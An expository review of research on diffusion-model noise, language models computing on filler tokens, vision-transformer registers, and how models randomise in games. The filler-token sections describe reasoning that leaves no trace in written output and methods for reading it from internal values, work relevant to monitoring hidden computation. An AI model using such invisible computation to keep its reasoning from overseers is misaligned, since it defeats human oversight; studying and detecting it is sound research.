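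Colour also depends on the low frequencies of the noise. *Colorful-Noise* (2026) combined the low, middle and high frequencies of ten noise samples in all 1,000 possible ways, and the resulting pictures grouped mainly by which sample supplied the low frequencies.

The noise becomes an unintended channel when it overrides the prompt, as it may do with the number of objects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on synthetic pictures of up to 50 objects, then paired each of 100 noise samples with 3,000 prompts. For a given noise sample, the model put objects in nearly the same places whatever the prompt, and tended to draw a particular number of them. When the researchers trained the model with noise they had weakened where objects belonged, the share of exactly correct counts rose from 20.0% to 85.3%. This shows that the model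 can follow a layout in the noise, but not that ordinary noise determines the count, because the training had made the noise informative.

In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested models without such training. They changed one thing at a time in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and measured how much of the layout remained (1 means all of it) and how much the number of objects changed (0.5 means a factor of roughly 1.6). The layout figures are for large requests.

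| Change | Layout kept | Movement, 2–8 requested | Movement, 12–30 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different number in the prompt | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Same number written in digits | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| New noise | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Only the fine noise redrawn | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The images in the last row kept their layout even though 98% of the noise's variance had been replaced. When the prompt asked for a small number of objects, that number influenced the count much more than anything else did. When it asked for a large number, writing "12" instead of "twelve" changed the count almost as much as asking for a different number, and asking for more objects did not reliably produce more. So the coarse noise determined the composition but not the count, contrary to what Zhao and colleagues had concluded from their retrained model. The result varies between models, and FLUX.2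 [klein] and Qwen-Image still loosely followed the requested number up to 25.

Yue and Vance put a trace of an image back into the noise by starting from a noisy picture of a grid with the requested number of objects. People counted the correct number in 59% of the results, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave the number. The results kept the grid's count even when the prompt named a different one.

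## Language models that compute on filler tokens

Some language models answer more questions correctly when a row of dots comes between the question and the answer. The dots are *filler tokens*, tokens that contain no information about the question. They help by letting the model do more computation before it answers, unlike the starting noise of a diffusion model, which affects the picture because it contains patterns that the network can use. Counting from 1 to 100 or listing animals can serve the same purpose as the dots.

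### Why a meaningless token adds computation

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates all the lists. The layer uses attention to collect information from a token and the ones before it, then processes that information to update the token's list. A model with L layers therefore makes T × L updates when it reads T tokens, and each filler token adds L more. DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, so 100 filler tokens add 6,100 updates.

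A filler token, such as a dot, determines only the starting values of the list of numbers the model computes at that position. After a few layers, the list can contain information that attention has gathered from the question. Two neighbouring dots start out alike, but the model can distinguish them by position and could use them for different parts of the problem.

Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but they do not allow longer chains of dependent steps. A result first computed at a dot in layer 20 is available to later positions only from layer 21 onwards, so no chain can span more than the model's 61 layers, however many dots there are. Written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, avoids this limit. When the model writes an intermediate result such as "74", that token enters at the bottom layer, and the model has another 61 layers to build on it. A dot cannot carry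 a result back to the bottom layer because it is the same token whatever the model has computed.

Many problems can still benefit from the extra width. Take the expression

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means division without a remainder. A model could work out 77 − −56 at one position and −35 × 23 at another, in the same layers.

The filler has to follow the question, because the causal mask stops a token from using information from later tokens. Filler at the beginning of a prompt should therefore not help, according to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Researchers can use this prediction to test whether a gain comes from computation on the question.

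### From no benefit to a clear one

The first tests of filler tokens were negative. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether written reasoning helps merely because it gives a model more tokens to compute on. They replaced the reasoning with "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest of 100 reasoning samples for the same question, and found no benefit. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 produce text such as "a b c d e" before solving a problem, and also found no benefit.

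Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let’s Think Dot by Dot* that small transformers can learn to use filler tokens, and that on certain tasks filler works as well as written reasoning. But the models needed training on written reasoning for the same task, broken into steps that could run in parallel.

In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that several large models benefit from filler tokens without any such training. After seeing ten solved examples, the models had to answer mathematics problems immediately. The filler was a count to 100 for generated arithmetic and to 300 for fairly easy competition problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

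| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Competition, no filler | Competition, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 45.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 39.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 46.1 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 16.6 | 16.9 |

Repeating the problem several times helped the strongest Claude models about as much as filler did, and it helped weaker models more reliably than filler. The earliest model to gain measurably from repetition was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, so the ability had existed for some time before anyone noticed it. Filler can also disrupt a model. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell by 21 points with filler.

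Greenblatt's tests also showed that the gain came from the filler tokens themselves rather than from the prompt's explanation that they gave Opus 4.5 extra space to process the problem. When the prompt announced filler but included none, accuracy on the competition problems stayed at 45.8%. With filler, accuracy was 50.4% without the explanation and 51.1% when the prompt called the tokens distractors.

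### What two models do with the dots

In July 2026, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined this computation inside DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, another Chinese model with public weights. They chose four tasks with an intermediate value that they could look for:

- adding a number to a single fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93;
- adding two facts, the atomic numbers of two chemical elements;
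- naming a letter of a word that the model first has to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana;
- solving a small system of equations with invented variable names.

In one example of the last task, the prompt defines *bec* as 50 and *cad* as 2 × *bec* − 21, and the model must find 2 × *cad* − 29. Starting from 50, the steps give 100, 79, 158 and the answer, 129. The prompt contains all the information needed, so the model doesn't have to recall any facts. The other variables in the list don't affect the answer.

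Each prompt included five solved examples that also contained filler. The table shows accuracy in per cent without filler and with the kind and amount of filler that helped most.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, none | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, none | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 | 72 | – | – |
| Two facts | 21 | 24 | 27 | 36 |
| Letter of a recalled word | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
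| System of equations | 31 | 61 | 18 | 36 |

Kimi K2 received easier equations, so the last row is not a comparison of the two models. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, but scrambled sequences did less well. Filler before the question did not help, as the causal mask would suggest.

The filler can also come from the model itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, solved 28.7% of the equations without filler, 39.2% after producing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. These figures cover only the 71% of attempts in which it followed the required format.

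Brauer and colleagues measured DeepSeek V3's attention to see how information about the question reaches the answer position. With or without filler, most of the answer position's attention went to the instructions and examples. Without filler, the share going to the question peaked at 15.8% in layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3–4%, while the filler received 13% when there were ten tokens and 18% when there were 100. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another, so the answer position gets much of its information about the question through the filler instead of directly.

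### One addition, layer by layer

Suppose DeepSeek V3 has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with ten dots after the question. It must recall 74 and 6 and add them to get 80. A technique called the *logit lens* can show where these numbers appear. It takes the list of numbers at some position and layer and puts it through the model's final output step, as if there were no layers left, to see which tokens score highest. Brauer and colleagues did this for 244 such additions that the model had answered correctly, and considered only tokens that were numbers. The values were most readable in these places:

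1. The first atomic number, 74 in this example, was clearest at the label "Filler:" just before the dots, in layer 50. It was the top number there in 78.7% of cases.
2. The second, here 6, was clearest at one of the dots in layer 51, where it was the top number in 57.8% of cases.
3. The sum was clearest at the answer position in layer 59, in 88.5% of cases.

The two numbers were clearest at almost the same layer but at different positions, and their sum was clearest a few layers later. This is what one would expect if the extra positions let the model retrieve both numbers in parallel. Without filler, the numbers were harder to read and did not separate across positions. However, the lens shows a value only once it resembles an output token, so the model may have retrieved the numbers in earlier layers.

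When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were usually still present but their sum was not, so it had recalled the numbers and failed to add them. Filler turned about 9% of answers from wrong to right, but accuracy rose by only about three percentage points, so it must have turned roughly 6% from right to wrong.

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. In written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. With 25 dots, the steps spread over the filler positions but still ran in order from lower to higher layers, as they do at the answer position without filler. This agrees with the limit on depth. The model seems to do its usual single pass with more space, rather than work through the problem one dot at a time.

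### Transplants between questions

A readable number could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 pairs of questions that required adding the same number to different facts. They replaced what the model had stored at the filler positions for one question with what it had stored there for the other, and left everything else, including the text, unchanged.

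With 100 dots, the transplant moved the donor's answer from 96th to 11th place among the most likely next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6.4%. Most of the changes only spoiled the calculation.

A more precise transplant tested which filler positions hold each number in the two-fact additions. With 50 dots there were 53 filler positions, counting the label, and the first atomic number was readable at 12 of them. Transplanting only those 12 moved the donor's answer up 65 places, while transplanting all 53 moved it up 70. Transplanting the other 41 moved it up only 12 places. So the model reads each number from roughly the positions where it is readable with the lens.

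The transplants show that the answer depends on what the filler contains, but they don't measure how much the filler improves accuracy. Filler also draws attention away from the question, so part of its content may only replace information that the answer position would otherwise have read directly. In the two-fact task, for example, the transplants had a strong effect, but filler raised accuracy very little.

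### Recovering the intermediate values

Computation of this kind leaves no trace in the text. To find out how much they could recover from the model's internal values, Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that does not need to know the right answer:

1. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers.
2. From each token's score, it subtracts the average over many questions, which removes tokens that appear regardless of the question.
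3. It adds up the remaining scores and keeps the 50 highest tokens.
4. A second language model receives this list, without the question or the answer, and guesses which number, city or element the first model was working with.

The table shows how often, in per cent, the right value was among the top two candidates, counting only questions that DeepSeek V3 had answered correctly. For the two-fact task, both numbers had to be in the top two.

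| Task | Highest-scoring tokens alone | With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 84.8 | 94.3 |
| Two facts | 35.2 | 82.3 |
| Letter of a recalled word | 66.9 | 92.7 |
| System of equations | 82.1 | 82.6 |

Kimi K2's results with this judge were about 90% on the two tasks tested. The range of 82–94% thus depends partly on the judge's ability to use context. For example, a list for the two-fact task may contain "uranium" as well as 92. The judge needed both the words and the numbers. Without the words, it did no better than the raw tokens, and when random numbers replaced the two correct ones, its score fell from 82.3% to 39.2%. It added almost nothing on the equations, whose variables have meaningless names.

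The procedure suits tasks whose steps are numbers or names. It cannot detect information that has no counterpart in the model's vocabulary. Neither model had been trained to make its computation hard to read.

### Thirteen models and 17 kinds of filler

If filler only provided space for computation, its wording should not matter much. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tested this in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026), using 17 kinds of filler, including counting, prime numbers, animals, US states and random characters. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating nested arithmetic expressions and counting the variables in a piece of code.

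With ten solved examples, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either. The largest gain among the 13 models compared, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably misleading, because the model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instructions. The researchers discarded those answers, which may have left mostly easy problems. Opus 4.5 had the same problem until they inserted "Answer:" themselves, which forced it to answer at once. Its accuracy then fell from 67.4% to about 58%.

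The effect of wording was clearest in Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that did the most harm in a prompt without examples (*zero-shot*) did best with ten examples (*ten-shot*), and vice versa. Random numbers and the digits of pi hurt zero-shot but helped ten-shot. The average effect of 100 filler tokens across all 17 kinds was less than one point in both settings, but the standard deviation between kinds was 5.2 points zero-shot and 1.2 ten-shot. Every kind helped on counting variables, and none helped on arithmetic.

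To investigate why some kinds of filler help more than others, Baherwani and colleagues copied the internal values from a row of animal names into a row of Fibonacci numbers, which had helped less with counting variables. Copying at any of the sampled layers from 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy, while copying at layer 70 of 94 or later recovered none. They conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. However, copying at the lowest layer was bound to work, because it is almost the same as replacing the words themselves. The decline in later layers is more informative, because it suggests that most of the useful information from the filler has already reached the answer position by then.

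### When the filler has no access to the question

Baherwani and colleagues got their most surprising result by blocking some of the attention in Qwen3-235B. If filler helps with multiplication because the model works on the numbers at the filler positions, the gain should disappear when those positions cannot attend to the question. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Examples and filler | Filler cannot draw on | No filler | Filler | Filler, blocked |
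|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, counting | anything before it | 41.8 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| None, counting | the question | 42.1 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| None, counting | other filler | 42.0 | 50.8 | 48.1 |
| Ten, random numbers | anything before it | 64.3 | 66.4 | 68.4 |
| Ten, random numbers | the question | 63.9 | 67.0 | 67.5 |

Filler still raised accuracy when it was blocked from drawing on anything before it, and so could not have computed anything about the particular multiplication. Accuracy with unblocked counting filler varied between 47.2% and 50.8% across runs of the same test, so the small differences between the last two columns mean little. In a separate run without examples, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.9% with unblocked filler and to 60.7% with blocked filler.

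One way it could still help is by shifting attention. The weights in an attention step always add up to one, so any weight on the filler has to come from somewhere else. If the filler receives a share f, the result of the step is

(1 − f) × c + f × v

where c is what the step would have collected without filler and v is the filler's own contribution. When the filler has no access to the question, it offers the same values for every question. It can then only weaken the rest of the input or add a fixed nudge, but either might improve the answer if the model had been paying too much attention to something irrelevant.

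Models already use some tokens as *attention sinks*. A sink, often the first token in the text, receives a large share of the attention weight because an attention step has to put its weight somewhere even when nothing is relevant. Brauer and colleagues distinguish filler from attention sinks because their transplants carried information about a particular question. That is convincing for DeepSeek V3, but Qwen's blocked filler could well have acted like a sink.

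Filler can also change how a model answers. Qwen3.5-397B multiplied correctly 90.6% of the time with ten examples. Using animal names as filler brought its accuracy close to zero because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced very long outputs. Using Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

A test by Baherwani and colleagues may be a subtler case. They told Qwen3-235B to write "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. Without filler, it never did. With counting as filler, it did so for 98.8% of odd products, while its accuracy on even products fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, which takes hardly any calculation to check. The filler therefore probably made the model more likely to follow the instruction, rather than providing extra computation it needed to work out the answer.

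Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, reported gains that are hard to attribute to just one of these explanations. They added spaces, full stops and other characters to prompts without examples and tested six models. The smallest, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, gained the most, up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, whereas Greenblatt had found that weaker models gained little. Jang and colleagues suggest that small models benefit more because they have less capacity. But the best kind and amount of filler differed between models, so the largest gain partly reflects choosing the best of many attempts. Filler also worked much better before the word "Answer:" than after it, where a model is liable to continue the filler. This shows that the answer format matters, but putting filler before the question would have better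 tested whether the models use it for computation.

Opus 4.5 has been tested with filler before and after the question. On multiplication, repeating the word "pause" added 8.9 points after the question and 1.6 before it. On arithmetic, it added 6.7 points after the question and subtracted 1.6 before it. An attention sink or a cue to answer differently should have had some effect in either position. Extra computation on the question is therefore the best explanation for Opus 4.5, and the readouts from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 also support it. It does not explain Qwen's gain on multiplication, so an improvement from filler alone is not evidence of hidden reasoning.

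### Training a model to use extra tokens

Filler helps some models without any training for it, and training might strengthen the effect. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-235B. In one experiment, the model could write its own filler before multiplying two numbers, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct products. After about 30 steps, the model had settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits as filler. The reward did not apply directly to the filler tokens, but training could still affect them because the answer depended on the model's internal values at those tokens.

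The model's accuracy on multiplication without examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5% during training, but it no longer needed filler. In a test on 10,000 problems, it scored 73.62% with random numbers as filler and 73.19% without filler, a difference easily explained by chance. Training it to imitate filler sequences from Opus 4.5 also improved its accuracy, again equally with and without filler. According to the study, the useful part of Opus 4.5's computation is not in the tokens, so another model cannot copy it from them.

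Models have learned to use filler tokens when training gave them more to learn from. Goyal and colleagues added special *pause tokens* during a model's original training and obtained gains on several tests, but results were mixed when they introduced the tokens only in later fine-tuning. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a method that works in fine-tuning. It adds 64 new tokens with no meaning to a model's vocabulary and trains the model on questions with written reasoning, placing the new tokens between the reasoning and the answer. The answer position can draw on the question and the new tokens but not on the reasoning, so any help from the reasoning has to pass through the internal values at the new tokens. In alternate rounds, the model learns to produce the tokens from the question alone. Reinforcement learning follows these rounds.

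Qwen3-8B then solved 90.8% of a set of mathematics problems with an average output of 144 tokens. With ordinary written reasoning and similar training, it solved 92.6% but used 1,671 tokens. With reinforcement learning but without the preparatory rounds, it solved 82.0%. A version fine-tuned with pause tokens solved 78.6%, compared with 82.4% for the original model, which wrote about eight times as much as the pause-token version.

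These new tokens are no longer filler in the strict sense. A row of dots is always the same, but the model chooses each new token from 64, so a token can carry up to log₂ 64 = 6 bits back to the bottom layer and add depth as well as width. The order matters too. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%. (Random strings that a model writes for itself also feed varying text back in, and can help it choose at random.)

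### Background patches as storage

Something similar happens in vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of an image. A patch of plain sky adds little information to that in the neighbouring patches, so the network can use its position for other computation almost as freely as it can use that of a filler dot. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues described in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) how large networks, including DINOv2, use such positions.

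A small number of image patches, mostly in uniform background, had internal values far larger than the rest. A patch's own position and pixels were harder to recover from these values than from those of an ordinary patch. But a simple classifier given just one of these patches could identify the main object in the picture much better than one given an ordinary patch. The network had apparently discarded the local content of redundant patches and used the space for information about the whole image.

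This does little harm when the network classifies a picture. It hinders tasks that depend on what is at each location, such as outlining objects, because a patch of sky may then contain information about a dog elsewhere in the picture. Maps of the network's attention also show bright spots in empty areas.

The remedy is to add a few extra tokens to the input, called *registers*, which don't correspond to any part of the image. The network learns their starting values during training, and the designer discards them at the output. When Darcet and colleagues trained networks with registers, the unusually large values moved from the background to the registers, and the attention maps became smooth. Like the fourth channel that Chu and colleagues proposed for CycleGAN, registers give the network a separate place for information that it would otherwise store in the image.

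## Where language models get randomness when asked to choose at random

A row of dots lets a language model do more computation, but the dots are the same every time, and some tasks need an answer that varies even when the question does not. In matching pennies, for example, two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Row wins if the sides match, and Column wins if they differ. If Row always shows heads, Column can win every round by showing tails. Row's only protection is to show heads half the time, without a pattern. Choosing according to set probabilities in this way is called a *mixed strategy*, whereas a *pure strategy* always makes the same choice. Two strategies are in *equilibrium* when neither player could gain by changing only their own.

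Sampling gives a language model a source of randomness, but the model also has to assign the right probabilities to its options. If it is asked to flip a fair coin and gives "heads" a probability of 99%, it will answer "heads" about 99% of the time, however good the random number generator is.

Temperature is a poor way to correct a model's token probabilities. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together, whether or not they should be equal, and never changes their order. In a four-token example from *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the highest-scoring token has a probability of 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and 45% at a temperature of 2.

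### What models do when nobody mentions chance

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on an uneven version of matching pennies. Three have public weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each cell in the table lists Row's prize first, then Column's, as multiples of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000.

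| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns an average of p + 2(1 − p) from Left and 2p + (1 − p) from Right. In equilibrium these must be equal, because otherwise Column would always choose the better one and become predictable, so p = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns an average of kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. Raising Row's prize k should therefore change Column's probabilities but not Row's.

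The prompt described the prizes and asked for a choice. It did not suggest randomising, so the game shows what models do without that suggestion. Models made each decision in a new conversation. Foster wrote 12 versions of each problem by combining three pairs of letters as names for the actions, both ways of assigning the letters, and both orders of listing the actions.

When k was 2, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Top was listed first in half of the prompt versions, so Gemma 4 played Top as Row in exactly half of its replies, as the equilibrium requires. All the apparent randomness came from Foster's rotation of the prompts. Qwen3.8 chose the first-listed action in 1,432 replies, Nemotron in 1,438, and each of the commercial models in at least 348 of 360. The two actions are equally attractive when k = 2, and the models evidently used the order of the list to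 break the tie.

Pairs of replies from the same model to the same prompt matched 94–100% of the time, whereas two independent players following Row's equilibrium strategy would make the same choice half the time.

At k = 8, all six models played Top in 95–99.7% of replies, although the equilibrium probability was still one half. In the 2001 experiment that introduced this game, 96% of people also chose Top. Foster read 28 replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 at the higher values of k. In every one, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, but that it had to pick one action.

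That reasoning makes sense for a single decision, because both actions earn the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy. But an opponent who has seen the model play before can exploit its predictability. To estimate the opponent's gain, Foster chose the best response to half of the model's replies to each prompt and played it against the other half. This strategy earned 16–56% more than the equilibrium payoff, depending on the model.

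Sampling did make some choices vary. As Column, Gemma 4 played Left in 16.2% of replies at k = 4 and 14.7% at k = 8, with similar rates across all 12 versions. When it chose Left, the model argued that this gave the two players more money in total, and when it chose Right, it cited Right's larger equilibrium probability. Presumably small random differences early in the reasoning decided which argument it pursued. Nothing tied how often the model used each argument to the equilibrium, in which the probability of Left falls from 25% at k = 4 to 12.5% at k = 8. The observed rate at k = 8 is close to the equilibrium value, but probably by coincidence.

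### What they do when given the probabilities

A model might play a game badly because it picks the wrong strategy or because it can't carry out the right one. To test only the second possibility, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models which probabilities to use. One target, for example, was to choose J with probability 1/4 and F with probability 3/4. The nine targets ranged from 1/100 to 99/100.

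With written reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies to the unequal targets. They should have chosen the less likely letter about 666 times. Haiku and Gemini never chose the less likely letter either, and Luna chose it in 6 of 960 replies. Over all nine targets, the six models missed the target by 15.5–18.7 percentage points on average. Always choosing the more likely letter, and splitting evenly when the target was 1/2, would miss by 15.4 points.

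Qwen3.8's average error rose from 9.1 points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first. Many replies described an imaginary draw. A keyword search found a stated outcome in about 65% of Gemma 4's replies, but none of these draws led it to choose the less likely letter. An imaginary die roll is only text to which the model assigns a high probability, and by then the model already has information about which result would be typical.

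Option order mattered here too. With a target of 1/2, Gemini chose the letter named in the instruction 35% of the time when the prompt listed that letter first and 67% when it came second, for an average of 51%.

Higher temperatures did not help much. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, Gemma 4 chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 of its immediate answers to unequal targets. If a model gives one of two letters a probability of 99.99%, lowering that to 75% requires a temperature of ln 9,999 / ln 3 ≈ 8.4. But models start to produce other tokens at much lower temperatures. At a temperature of 2, 13% of Gemma 4's answers in the game were invalid.

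Foster then let the models make ten decisions in a row and see their earlier choices. With a target of 1/2, five of the six chose the named letter 49–55% of the time, but they switched letters between consecutive decisions 80–99% of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time. Seeing their earlier choices can therefore correct the frequencies and still leave each choice easy to predict from the last. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected from a fair coin. With a target of 1/3, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. At that target, most of the other models kept choosing the more likely letter almost every time.

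### Base and aligned models

Part of this predictability seems to come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1, which had only learned to predict text, with four *aligned* versions, further trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They asked each for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, while the aligned models strongly favoured 7. By a standard measure, the aligned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even distribution as the base model's. Seven was also the base model's most frequent answer, so the later training probably exaggerated an existing preference.

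When asked for ten numbers at once, the aligned models chose numbers more evenly but usually avoided repeating any. The base model's sequences most often contained three repetitions, as truly random sequences of this length do.

West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program that had access to their probabilities and always played the best reply to their most likely move. The games were rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game, in which the model hid in one of several places and the program searched one. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

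| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Best aligned version | −25.4 | −21.3 | −13.0 | 6.2 |
| Worst aligned version | −40.1 | −50.1 | −55.2 | −38.0 |
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

This is probably because the two kinds of training reward different things. A model trained to predict text has the lowest loss when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. A model trained on preferred answers can score well by giving the best answer every time. West and Potts did not test this explanation. Their models answered without written reasoning, and the base models also played far from perfectly, so alignment cannot fully explain the poor play.

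### Handing the draw to a tool

In another condition of Foster's experiment, the models could call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The prompt did not explain how to turn the number into a choice. The table shows the average error on the stated probabilities, in percentage points. It then shows, as percentages, how often the models played Top as Row at k = 8 and how often they used the tool for that decision.

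| Model | Error, no tool | Error, tool | Top, no tool | Top, tool | Used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 98 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 97.5 | 58.3 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 98.9 | 78.1 | 38 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 55 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 96.9 | 52.8 | 92 |

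The tool solved the problem for the stated probabilities. Even perfect randomisation would show an error of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the others, because the sample of replies was limited. Nearly all the replies chose the named letter when the number was below the letter's target probability, or used an equivalent rule.

In the game, the models had to decide for themselves that they needed a random number, and several did not. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions at k = 2, where it had no reason to prefer either action, but in only 7% at the higher values of k. The informed opponent could still earn 4–14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the models, but its gain against Haiku and Luna was too small to distinguish from zero.

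### Writing a random string first

A model can also choose at random without a tool if its prompt tells it how to use the sampler. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) proposed a prompt that tells the model to write a complex random string, then compute its choice from the whole string. The model can, for example, add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by the number of options and take the remainder. The string "k7Q", which is shorter than a real one would be, has the codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, which might stand for rock in rock-paper-scissors. To simulate a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, the model can divide by 10 and let remainders 0 to 2 stand for heads and 3 to 9 for tails.

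The randomness still comes from the sampler, but from many draws instead of one. Each character is a biased draw, and combining them removes most of the bias. Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, flip it five times and ask whether the number of heads is even. After one flip, the probability is 0.4. Each further flip keeps an even count even with probability 0.4 and makes an odd count even with probability 0.6, so the probabilities after the next four flips are

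0.52, 0.496, 0.5008, 0.49984

Five flips of a quite unfair coin thus give an almost perfectly fair choice. In general, the probability of an even number of heads after n flips is ½ + ½(1 − 2p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of heads.

The flips have to be independent. If all five were copies of the first, the count would be 5 or 0, and the result would be no fairer than a single flip.

Misaki and Akiba prove a more general result for M options, where M is a prime number no larger than the number of possible characters. Let dᵢ be the distance between the distribution of the i-th character's remainder and an even one, counted as half the sum of the absolute differences. If the characters are independent, the final choice differs from an even distribution by at most

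½ √(M − 1) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ)

For the coin, M is 2 and each dᵢ is 0.1, so the bound is ½ × 0.2⁵ = 0.00016, which equals the gap between 0.49984 and 0.5. The bound shrinks as the string grows, as long as most of the dᵢ stay clearly below 1/2.

Misaki and Akiba prove a second theorem for strings in which each character depends on the ones before it, as in a language model's output. It requires every character to keep some minimum probability, whatever came before, and the function that turns the string into a choice to be drawn at random from a suitable family, whereas a model just picks one. In 5,000 strings written by DeepSeek R1, no small group of characters dominated, and the remainders of neighbouring characters were almost independent. The conditions seem to hold approximately, though Misaki and Akiba checked them only for nearby characters.

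They tested five models on several sets of options, including a coin with a 30% chance of heads and a set of nine options, one with a probability of 36% and the other eight with 8% each. The table shows the distance from the target in percentage points, calculated like dᵢ, for batches of 100 replies.

| Model | Coin, ordinary prompt | Coin, string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, string |
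|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 29.7 | 6.2 | 63.8 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 10.8 | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| o4-mini | 28.0 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6 | 4.5 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 45.8 | 13.7 |

A score of 30 on the coin means the model always chose tails, and a score of 64 on the nine options means it always chose the most likely one. Without the string, most of these models nearly always made those choices, much like the newer ones in Foster's experiment. An ordinary random number generator scored 4.0 and 12.8, since 100 draws rarely match a target exactly, and the two models with the longest reasoning came close to those scores. DeepSeek R1 also played rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that looked for patterns in its moves. It roughly broke even with the string, but lost overall when told only to vary its moves.

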